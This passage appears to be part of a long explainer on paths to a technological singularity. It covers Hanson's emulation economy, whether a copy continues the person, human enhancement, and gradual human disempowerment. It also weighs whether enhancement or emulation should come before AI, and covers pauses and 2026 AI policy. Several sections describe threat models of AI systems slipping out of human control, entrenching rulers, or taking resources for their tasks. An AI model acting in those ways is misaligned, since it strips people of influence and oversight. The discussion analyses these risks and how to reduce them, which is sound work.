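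When progress is fast, a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability. Suppose one company is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If capabilities double every 13 weeks, its models are twice as capable as the rival's. If they double every two weeks, its models are about 90 times as capable. The rival could close some of the gap by stealing the leader's models or copying its methods, so the leader would have more reason to keep its work secret.

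If progress also needed better chips, AI companies would depend on the countries that make chips and chipmaking machinery, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought expects these countries to have considerable indirect influence, since they could withhold something the leader needed.

An explosion that needed robot-built factories would spread power most widely, because it would also involve mining, construction and energy. Forethought thinks it would favour countries willing to expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. Authoritarian governments might have an advantage because they can hold down consumption to pay for investment, but that means more of the power might belong to governments that ordinary people can't vote out.

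The pattern also depends on how far the software loop runs. If it stalled early, its leader would have to bargain with chipmakers and miners. A leader whose AI had improved a millionfold might instead design its own supply chain, or use threats to obtain one. Even if many countries and companies shared power, ordinary people might not. Miners and factory workers have often won concessions by striking, which they couldn't do if robots ran the mines and factories.

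### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Emulations would start with human values. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson argued that their society could still be very different from ours, mainly because of how copying them would affect wages.

An employer who can copy a good worker can hire as many copies as there are computers to run them. Another copy is worth making as long as it earns more than its hardware and electricity cost. Owners would therefore keep adding copies until competition pushed wages down to roughly that cost. Biological humans doing the same work would have to accept the same pay, even if it didn't cover food and rent.

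Emulations would at first cost too much to undercut human workers. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, the 20,000 GPUs that Schons thinks one emulation needs would cost $40,000 an hour. That cost would have to halve 11 times to reach about $20 an hour, which would take 22 years at one halving every two years. Each halving after that would push wages down further.

Hanson expected most emulations to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They would work for most of their waking hours, usually in virtual offices, and a typical one would run about a thousand times as fast as a human. He thought their economy might double every month or so. Biological people would lose their jobs, but those who owned shares or land could become very rich. A $10,000 investment that kept pace with monthly doubling would be worth about $41 million after a year. People without property, insurance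 or charity could starve.

A government could prevent this by taxing emulations or limiting their numbers, but its industries might then lose out to those of countries that didn't. Hanson also assumed that emulation would arrive before AI that could do most human jobs. AI is now so far ahead of emulation that his scenario is unlikely to happen in its original form. But the argument about wages also applies to AI agents, because companies can copy them just as easily and run them far more cheaply.

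### How people might treat copies

Hanson described short-lived copies of emulations that would do a few hours' work and then end. Someone might make one to write a report, keep the report and delete the copy. Hanson thought emulations could come to regard this much as people regard forgetting an evening at a party. That might happen, especially if employers preferred to copy people who felt that way. But their acceptance would show only that the copies consented, and they would have had little choice about the society they woke up in.

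The economist Bryan Caplan expected employers to go further and copy the most docile people, which would make emulations something like willing slaves. Hanson replied that slaves have usually been less productive than free workers at complicated jobs. That may be true of slaves who resent their position, but it is weak evidence about workers chosen for not resenting it.

Vinge feared something similar for minds in general. In his worst case, a superhuman civilisation would still have many small jobs for minds of roughly human ability. Some might closely resemble people but be dedicated to one task to a degree that we would now treat as a mental illness. He thought this might be more frightening than extinction.

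Research on emulations could cause harm even before anyone put them to work. If emulations have experiences, operators who altered copies by trial and error could leave some in pain or badly confused, and restoring a backup would end those copies. In 2014 Anders Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulation could have any mental property the original had, and treating it accordingly. This rule would apply to emulations of animals such as mice as well as people.

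Copying would also complicate political rights. If each of a person's 1,000 copies could vote, the owner of a large data centre could win an election by running more copies. Denying copies the vote would leave a population with human minds with no say in how others treated it.

### Whether a copy continues the person

People who hope to survive through emulation need it to preserve them, not just create someone similar. Asking the copy couldn't show whether the original person had survived, because the copy would say the procedure had worked either way.

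Suppose a company scans Anna and runs two copies. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Both copies have her memories, but by the next day they have had different experiences and could disagree with each other, so they are two people. They can't both be Anna, because then they would be the same person. There is no reason to pick one of them as the real Anna, so strictly speaking neither is.

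Parfit concluded that identity matters less than most people think. Anna's memories, character and plans would continue in both copies, and he thought that was about as good as ordinary survival. Philosophers who believe that a person is a living animal disagree. They think Anna dies when the technicians slice up her brain, whatever happens in the data centre afterwards.

David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that gradual replacement would be the safest approach to uploading a mind. Nobody has a way to do this, but if surgeons replaced one neuron at a time with an artificial part that did the same job, there would be no obvious moment at which the patient stopped existing.

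The dispute has a large effect on what humanity would get out of a singularity caused by emulation. If Parfit is right, emulation lets some existing people take part, but if his opponents are right, the scanned people die and others with their memories take their place. The dispute doesn't affect whether emulation would cause a singularity, because a copy could be a good researcher on any of these views.

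### Humans as their own successors

Someone who becomes more intelligent through genes or an implant remains a living human. Vinge hoped that if humans became their own successors in this way, memories of their origins would soften any injustices that followed. He had expected intelligence amplification to offer some clearly safer approaches to a singularity, but after examining his proposals, he admitted that they might only provide more options.

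One of Vinge's early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The size of this elite depends on how well the technology works. If 5% of children came from the best of ten embryos and gained 7 IQ points as a result, they would make up about 15% of the people with an IQ above 145. This would be a noticeable advantage, but not enough to let them rule everyone else.

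Iterated selection could lead to a different outcome. Suppose it raised the IQs of 1% of children by 57 points, half of what the simple calculation gives for ten rounds, and their IQs varied as much as other people's. That group would make up about 86% of people with IQs above 145. They would probably dominate science, and perhaps business and politics too.

Prices might fall, as they did for phones, but people who were already adults by then could only have enhanced children, not be enhanced themselves. Implants would be fairer in this respect, because someone who couldn't afford one at 30 might get one at 40.

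Vinge also had doubts about human nature, because evolution has led people to treat competition as deadly, even though losers in a modern economy can often copy the winners' methods or join their companies. He suggested that a newly built mind might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon". In 2010 he repeated the warning, calling humans "naturally bloody-minded". He thought extreme amplification would be dangerous if it happened abruptly, though it might also be gradual.

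Evolution also gave people sympathy, guilt and love for their children. An engineer who started from nothing would leave these out along with the aggression, and would have to find a way to put the useful ones back. A mind can also do harm without aggression, for example by taking electricity it needs for its task. Vinge's point is therefore a weaker argument for AI than it seems. It is a better argument for caution about suddenly giving a few people large advantages.

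Enhanced people would at least be easier to understand than AI, because they would have parents, friends and a need for sleep. Thousands of them would also disagree with one another, so if one turned out to be a tyrant, others would be able to resist. By contrast, a million copies of one AI model could all have the same fault.

Mistakes would still be hard to undo. A clinic could stop selecting embryos for a variant that turned out to cause depression, but the people who already had it would live with it for decades and might pass it on. Surgeons can remove many implants, but someone who had relied on one for years might lose abilities they used every day. The same could happen if the maker stopped supporting the implant.

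### Surveillance, dependence and shared control

Personal devices let nearly everybody take part, but they also record people who don't use them. Suppose one person in ten wears a device that records conversations. Somebody who talks to 20 people in a day would have about an 88% chance of talking to at least one wearer. Refusing to buy the device would do little to protect that person's privacy.

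Anyone who could search all those recordings would have great power, even without superhuman intelligence. A government could find out who had met a dissident, and an employer could find out who had talked about forming a union. Digital Gaia would extend this surveillance to streets and buildings.

Dependence is harder to notice, since a device that does more for its user usually seems better. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to provide affection and patience as well as information. They compare opting out of AI to going to court without a lawyer, which the rules may allow but few people would risk. A company that changed the model behind millions of AI companions and advisers could then change what many people believe, perhaps unintentionally.

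Networks of people seem more promising. In 2010, Vinge thought this route and intelligence amplification gave hope that something like humanity could guide further progress. He had been less sure in 1993, when he acknowledged that even an internet that woke up together with all humankind could be a nightmare. He cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which most people on Earth have merged into one mind. Members of such a mind cannot leave it or disagree with it.

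A network can also cause harm with nobody in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single actor or event behind it. Something similar happened on a small scale in financial markets on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, as automated trading programs at many firms reacted to one another. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and US prosecutors were still bringing charges over it five years later.

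The exchanges undid part of the damage by cancelling trades at absurd prices, which they could do because they had complete records and the authority to reverse sales. Damage caused by a network that controlled water and electricity could not be reversed this way. Switching the network off might stop the fault, but it would also shut down the pumps that supply water.

### Competition and concentrated power

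Most of these dangers get worse when people compete. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every leading AI company invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. On other routes, owners of emulations could gain by giving them less rest, and parents might choose risky selection methods because other parents did. If every child gained 7 IQ points, all the parents would have paid for the gain, but no child would move up the class rankings.

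Companies can also compete on safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top". He argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better if the company is among the leaders. His examples of safety measures that cost Anthropic money include its support for state AI laws and strong safeguards against biological weapons.

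The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin had criticised Anthropic, partly for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. His examples are evidence that competition doesn't decide everything, and so is Cotra's report that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. But a company whose strategy requires it to be at the front has a reason to abandon any precaution that would make it fall behind.

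Superhuman intelligence could also make power easier to keep. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders or change sides. A leader with enough obedient AI systems, or enough copies of one loyal emulation, would need far fewer people to cooperate. Enhanced people would be harder to control than these systems or copies, although a small group of them might replace the old rulers.

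### The gradual loss of human influence

People could lose power even if no AI rebelled and nobody staged a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they need people. Workers produce goods, and their wages let them decide what companies make. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them.

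If AI could do all this work better, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, so they would have less reason to care what voters wanted. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could pay for political campaigns and shape public opinion. In 1993, Vinge reported a blunter version of this idea from Eric Drexler, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

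Rising output and wages could hide the fact that AI is replacing human labor. Suppose a product requires 100 tasks and any worker can do any of them. If AI does 50 of the tasks almost for free, the same workers can finish the rest twice as fast, so output per worker doubles. If AI does 90, output per worker rises tenfold. Wages can rise too, as long as every product still needs some human work. Once AI can do the last task, no employer has to pay a person more than the AI costs. In the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise and then collapse even before AI can do everything.

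Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people would stay comfortable but have less and less say in decisions. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, workers would still earn about 1.7 times as much in total as before. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

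The argument applies to every route on which something cheaper replaces ordinary workers. In Hanson's economy the replacements are emulations, so human values might survive while most living humans lost their influence. The argument applies less well to genetic selection, because enhanced people would still be citizens who worked, paid taxes and needed food.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society heading for disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lost their jobs or their say in government would form movements, and politicians would respond. He adds that people act on what they expect, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. The prospect of a singularity might therefore cause social upheaval before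 the technology arrived.

This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, since Jedlička expects serious conflict. Workers can strike only while employers still need them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on protesters only while armies still rely on human soldiers. Opposition that formed only after wages collapsed would have lost its best means of pressure.

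Another reply is that well-aligned AI would help people protect themselves. If everyone had an honest and capable adviser, it could tell them how to keep their influence. This would help, but it wouldn't remove the competition. An honest adviser might correctly tell a company that it will go bankrupt unless it replaces its staff, and tell every other company the same. Stopping the process would take an agreement between the companies, which good advisers might make easier to reach.

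In 2010, Vinge found hope in the idea that machines should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup", since disasters can happen to any kind of being. That might be a reason for machines to keep some people alive, but not to give them power.

Institutions that already work may offer better protection. Governments that live on oil revenue have often ignored their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. It invests much of the money in a fund that belongs to the whole population. A country that set up a similar fund for AI profits before its workers lost their bargaining power might keep its democracy too. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, pay taxes and serve in the army.

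## Attempts to choose which route comes first

In 1993 Vinge thought that people could not prevent a singularity but could influence what kind it would be. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and wrote that "we are the initiators" and so have some freedom to set the initial conditions. He admitted that the right push might not be obvious. One candidate is to change the order of the routes, so that people build superhuman AI only after a safer technology has made them better able to control it.

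### Differential development

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. Bostrom doubted that anyone could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order.

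One of his examples was molecular nanotechnology. Self-replicating nanomachines could destroy the natural environment, so he wanted people to have defences before many states could build nanotechnology weapons. He also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help design the defences quickly, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so nanotechnology might be worth having first if people needed to reach superintelligence through uploads instead of AI.

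Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that, by this reasoning, building superintelligence was itself a safety measure. Few people would say so now, and Nielsen objects that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. Bostrom's emphasis had changed by 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought faster chips were probably bad because they would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding.

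Nielsen found similar disagreement about brain implants. Some well-informed people told him that implants were obviously protective because they would help humans keep up with AI, while others thought them obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use them to control people. He wonders whether opinions about which technologies are safe just follow whichever danger people are discussing most. A plan for which technologies to develop first has to last for decades, and its author may later reverse the judgement it rests on.

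### The combined risk of two transitions

If machines eventually surpass every kind of enhanced or emulated human, as Bostrom expects, developing another technology first only postpones superhuman AI. People would then have to survive two transitions, one to the earlier technology and one to AI. Bostrom thinks a first transition to emulation would probably be safer than a first transition to AI, but he finds the effect on total risk unclear.

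Suppose that building superhuman AI soon has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose also that developing brain emulation first has an 8% chance of catastrophe, and that emulated researchers then lower the risk from AI to 15%. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the two transitions is 1 − 0.92 × 0.85, or 21.8%, which is slightly worse than building AI directly. Developing emulation first reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI below about 13%.

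Waiting has risks of its own, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If these have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation, 30 years of waiting adds a risk of about 3%, and the risk from AI would have to fall to about 10% to make emulation worthwhile. Delay also means that some people alive now will die of diseases that a superhuman AI might have cured. Bostrom thought that anyone who cares only about people already living has more reason to favour speed.

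The second transition would probably be less explosive than a direct one, and a mind should be easier to control when it isn't much cleverer than its controllers. But nobody knows how much these advantages would reduce the risk.

### The case for enhancing humans first

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence was perhaps to enhance human biology and institutions first. He favoured this path even though it would bring AI sooner, because more competent people would then oversee the transition.

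Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more urgent version of the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and they think people aren't intelligent enough to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, or even to tell reliably whether they have solved it. They compare current efforts to alchemy, whose practitioners sincerely believed they could make gold. Alchemists could fail and try again, but a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AI can do the work instead, because a system clever enough to solve the problem would also be dangerous, and nobody could check its solution.

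Yudkowsky and Soares propose raising the intelligence of some researchers a step or two above that of Einstein or von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and expect an idea to work only when it would. They would also keep ordinary human emotions and social motives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these researchers might try to seize power, so they recommend enhancing people slowly, starting with visibly altruistic ones, and putting them in a well-designed institution.

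The weakest step is the assumption that greater intelligence brings better judgement. Von Neumann is a discouraging example, because in an anecdote that Bostrom repeats, he was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. One anecdote proves little, but nobody has been able to study people much cleverer than von Neumann.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years working on how to control superhuman AI before concluding that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve the problem, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*. He now works on human enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, he asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. He argues that if it wouldn't, and if today's level of intelligence is unlikely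 to be the best, then raising it probably helps, though he acknowledges that this isn't a proof.

He also thinks enhancement would weaken the motive for building AI, because millions of gifted researchers could supply the cures and inventions that people hope to get from it. He expects the extra intelligence to help safety work more than work on making AI powerful, which can proceed by learning from repeated failures. People trying to make the first superhuman AI safe may get only one attempt, so they have to rely more on thinking the problem through.

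### How enhancement could backfire

Benson-Tilsen set out the opposing case himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he doesn't believe every argument in it. Researchers who make AI more capable can run quick experiments and combine one new idea with many others, so a lot of people can contribute at once. Alignment researchers can run fewer useful experiments, because the most important problems may appear only in a superhuman system. Newcomers also have to understand why many approaches fail before they can add anything. Many fairly clever people would therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, which would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary ones. Regulation might gain least, since it depends on persuasion and negotiation among mostly unenhanced politicians and voters.

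Even speeding up alignment and AI research equally might not help. If alignment would take 40 years and superhuman AI 20, doubling the speed of both would cut these times to 20 and 10 years, and AI would still arrive first.

The most troubling objection is based on what clever people already do. Money and status draw talented people into AI companies despite years of warnings, and enhanced people might make the same choice. One reader replied that millions of living people have IQs above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI.

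Yudkowsky and Soares could partly avoid it by halting AI development and choosing whom to enhance. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, since he considers restricting access largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Genetic methods don't fit the plan to start with visibly altruistic people in any case, because an embryo has no record of altruism, so an institution could only choose among enhanced people after they had grown up.

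### The case for emulating humans first

Supporters of emulation hope to start from a familiar kind of mind. *Superintelligence 27* describes the advantages Bostrom considered and his doubts about each. People have a fair idea how humans behave, but much less idea how an edited emulation would. Emulations would inherit human values, but a copy accurate enough to do useful work might still fail to preserve the original person's character, and humans are often unkind. The takeoff might also be slower and so easier to control, but that would give rival groups time to build their own emulations.

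A more basic problem is that the research might only partly succeed. Bostrom expected it to produce brain-inspired AI first. Benson-Tilsen develops this objection in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, arguing that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad because it would give AI companies parts of the brain's learning machinery without giving anyone a trustworthy emulated person. Modellers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge by training the model until it worked, and each gap filled this way would make the model less human. A secret project could in principle finish before anything leaked, but he doubts that anyone could keep such a large project secret.

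Brain research has contributed little to recent AI, which is some evidence against this fear. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet worked out enough for AI developers to use. He points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that wants to discover the brain's core algorithm. One reader who mostly agreed with him made an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which seems reasonable because a wiring map doesn't reveal how a brain learns.

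Emulation may also arrive too late. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites researcher Anders Sandberg's median date of 2064 for emulation. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, broadly accepts Schons's earlier dates, but notes that they seem to be for emulating a generic brain that can't learn. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

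AGI could then speed up emulation, but much of the work is physical. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study learning. Technicians would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a person's brain. Scanning one human brain within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes. The post estimates that the first emulation would come about six months after AGI if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year after.

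By then, AI would probably be better and far cheaper at nearly all intellectual work. One per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations, at no more than about five times human speed. The author therefore thinks emulations would matter only if the world stopped improving AI and waited for them, and gives about a 1% chance that it does so and emulations turn out to be useful.

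On the same estimates, preparing now would help very little. Spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because AI could redo most of the work. That helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed during the time saved. If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulation takes T months, the probability that finishing Δ months sooner makes the difference is about hΔe^(−hT). This is highest when h = 1/T, where it is about 0.9% for T = 12 and Δ = 0.3.

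Most of these numbers are guesses, but the order of events would reverse only if emulation arrived at least a decade earlier than estimated, or AI at least a decade later.

### How long AI would have to wait

A developer can train a new AI model in about three months. Bostrom put the minimum length of a human generation at about 15 years, and noted that uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly. Human enhancement can therefore come first only if AI development slows down. The table gives estimates of how long the slowdown would have to last. These include 10 to 20 years for enhanced researchers to work on alignment, since Yudkowsky and Soares say such researchers would need years or decades.

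| What comes first | Time until it can help | Slowdown in AI required |
|---|---|---|
| Children chosen with today's genetic scores | About 25 years | 35–45 years, for a gain of about 7 IQ points |
| Children with much stronger genetic enhancement | 5–10 years to develop the methods, then 15–25 for the children to grow up | 30–55 years |
| Enhanced adults | Probably decades | Decades |
| Human emulations, without help from AGI | Roughly 20–40 years | 20–40 years, plus time for their research |
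| Human emulations, with help from AGI | Six months to more than a year | A year or more, starting once AGI exists |

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of 5 to 10 years for stronger methods assumes a programme costing perhaps $200 million to $1 billion. One of his readers guessed about 50 years, because researchers would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up healthy before they tried anything stronger. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancing adults would be quicker. Geneticists can use data from people already alive, but nobody has comparable data on making adults more intelligent, so each idea would need experiments lasting months or years.

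He accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that it's still worth pursuing. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50. Making the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 would therefore prevent disaster in about 5% of cases. If the yearly chance is 10%, the figure is about 1%.

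Those would be large benefits for a modest investment, but the calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. In the more hopeful example, AGI also arrives within the 40 years in 87% of cases. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AGI is so near, partly because he thinks current AI mostly copies what humans have already worked out. That view is harder to defend now that AI systems find original mathematical proofs.

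Changing which route comes first would therefore depend mostly on a pause, but *A path to human autonomy* argues that nobody can count on a delay of more than a few years. An agreement with a 5% chance of breaking down each year would have a 95% chance of lasting one year but only a 21% chance of lasting 30.

A pause would also get harder to enforce over time. Inspectors can find the data centres that large training runs need, but as Benson-Tilsen points out, researchers can develop new theory on ordinary computers. Suppose that every three years during a 30-year pause, chips became twice as good and researchers halved the computation needed to train a given model. By the end, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today could be trained on one. A long pause would therefore have to restrict chips and perhaps even theoretical research.

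Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that enhancement can't run alongside AI development, and that shutting down the AI companies has to come first. Benson-Tilsen adds that a pause is wasted if nobody uses it to prepare a lasting solution, and compares such a pause to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull.

### Whether restraint can last

Human germline editing, which changes genes that future generations inherit, is a partial counterexample to Vinge's claim that a ban only lets somebody else get there first. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique in pregnancies yet. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and in 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. But a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to imitate him. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and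 colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the use of edited embryos in pregnancies, and none expressly permitted it.

Countries gave up little by this restraint, however, because editing embryos for intelligence brings a country no benefit for two decades, while a company can sell a better AI model within weeks. Governments have also restrained enhancement more than AI, the opposite of what supporters of enhancement want. Many governments forbid embryo editing and some forbid choosing embryos by polygenic scores, but few do much to stop AI from improving AI.

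A single violation could also matter far more for AI than for gene editing. He Jiankui's experiments affected three children, whereas Bostrom worried about technologies for which one breach could be fatal. But Bostrom was writing mainly about technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories, while the leading AI models need huge numbers of chips. Manufacturers make the best chips with machines from ASML, which has a near-monopoly. Nielsen notes that the US has used this monopoly to restrict sales to China, and that copying the machines might take well over a decade. He compares bans to door locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

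Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown but have not achieved one. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading company paused, and Musk launched xAI that July. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, Anthropic also committed in 2023 to stop if the risks were too high, but later dropped that commitment.

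*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) comes close to Vinge's argument. Amodei writes that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would carry on, so he would rather deny them chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Later that year Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause. A company gives up little by making such a call unless its rivals accept, so the call is better evidence that Anthropic is worried than that it is holding back. The slower training that Cotra reports at OpenAI and Anthropic is real restraint, but far less than enhancement would require.

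Other proposals don't depend on trust, or don't depend on a halt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, much as nuclear powers deter attacks. This might prevent a sudden bid for superintelligence if rivals detected it in time, but decades of such threats could also start a war. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes policy ideas that amount to differential development within AI. Governments would steer chips and researchers towards applying AI, towards making automated research safer and towards helping society withstand attacks. Clark also lists extending America's lead, which would provide more time only if pursuing it didn't make everyone else hurry.

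Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). According to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), the government's AI Security Institute had written to him the day before that no known method makes an AI model behave consistently as its developers intend.

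Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A pause would need these measures, though they don't amount to one. No country will hold back for long if it can't tell whether the others are doing the same.

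Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has put this agreement ahead of its own AI law. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, lists the main obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The presidency lasts a year, long enough for a developer to train about four models, each building on the last.
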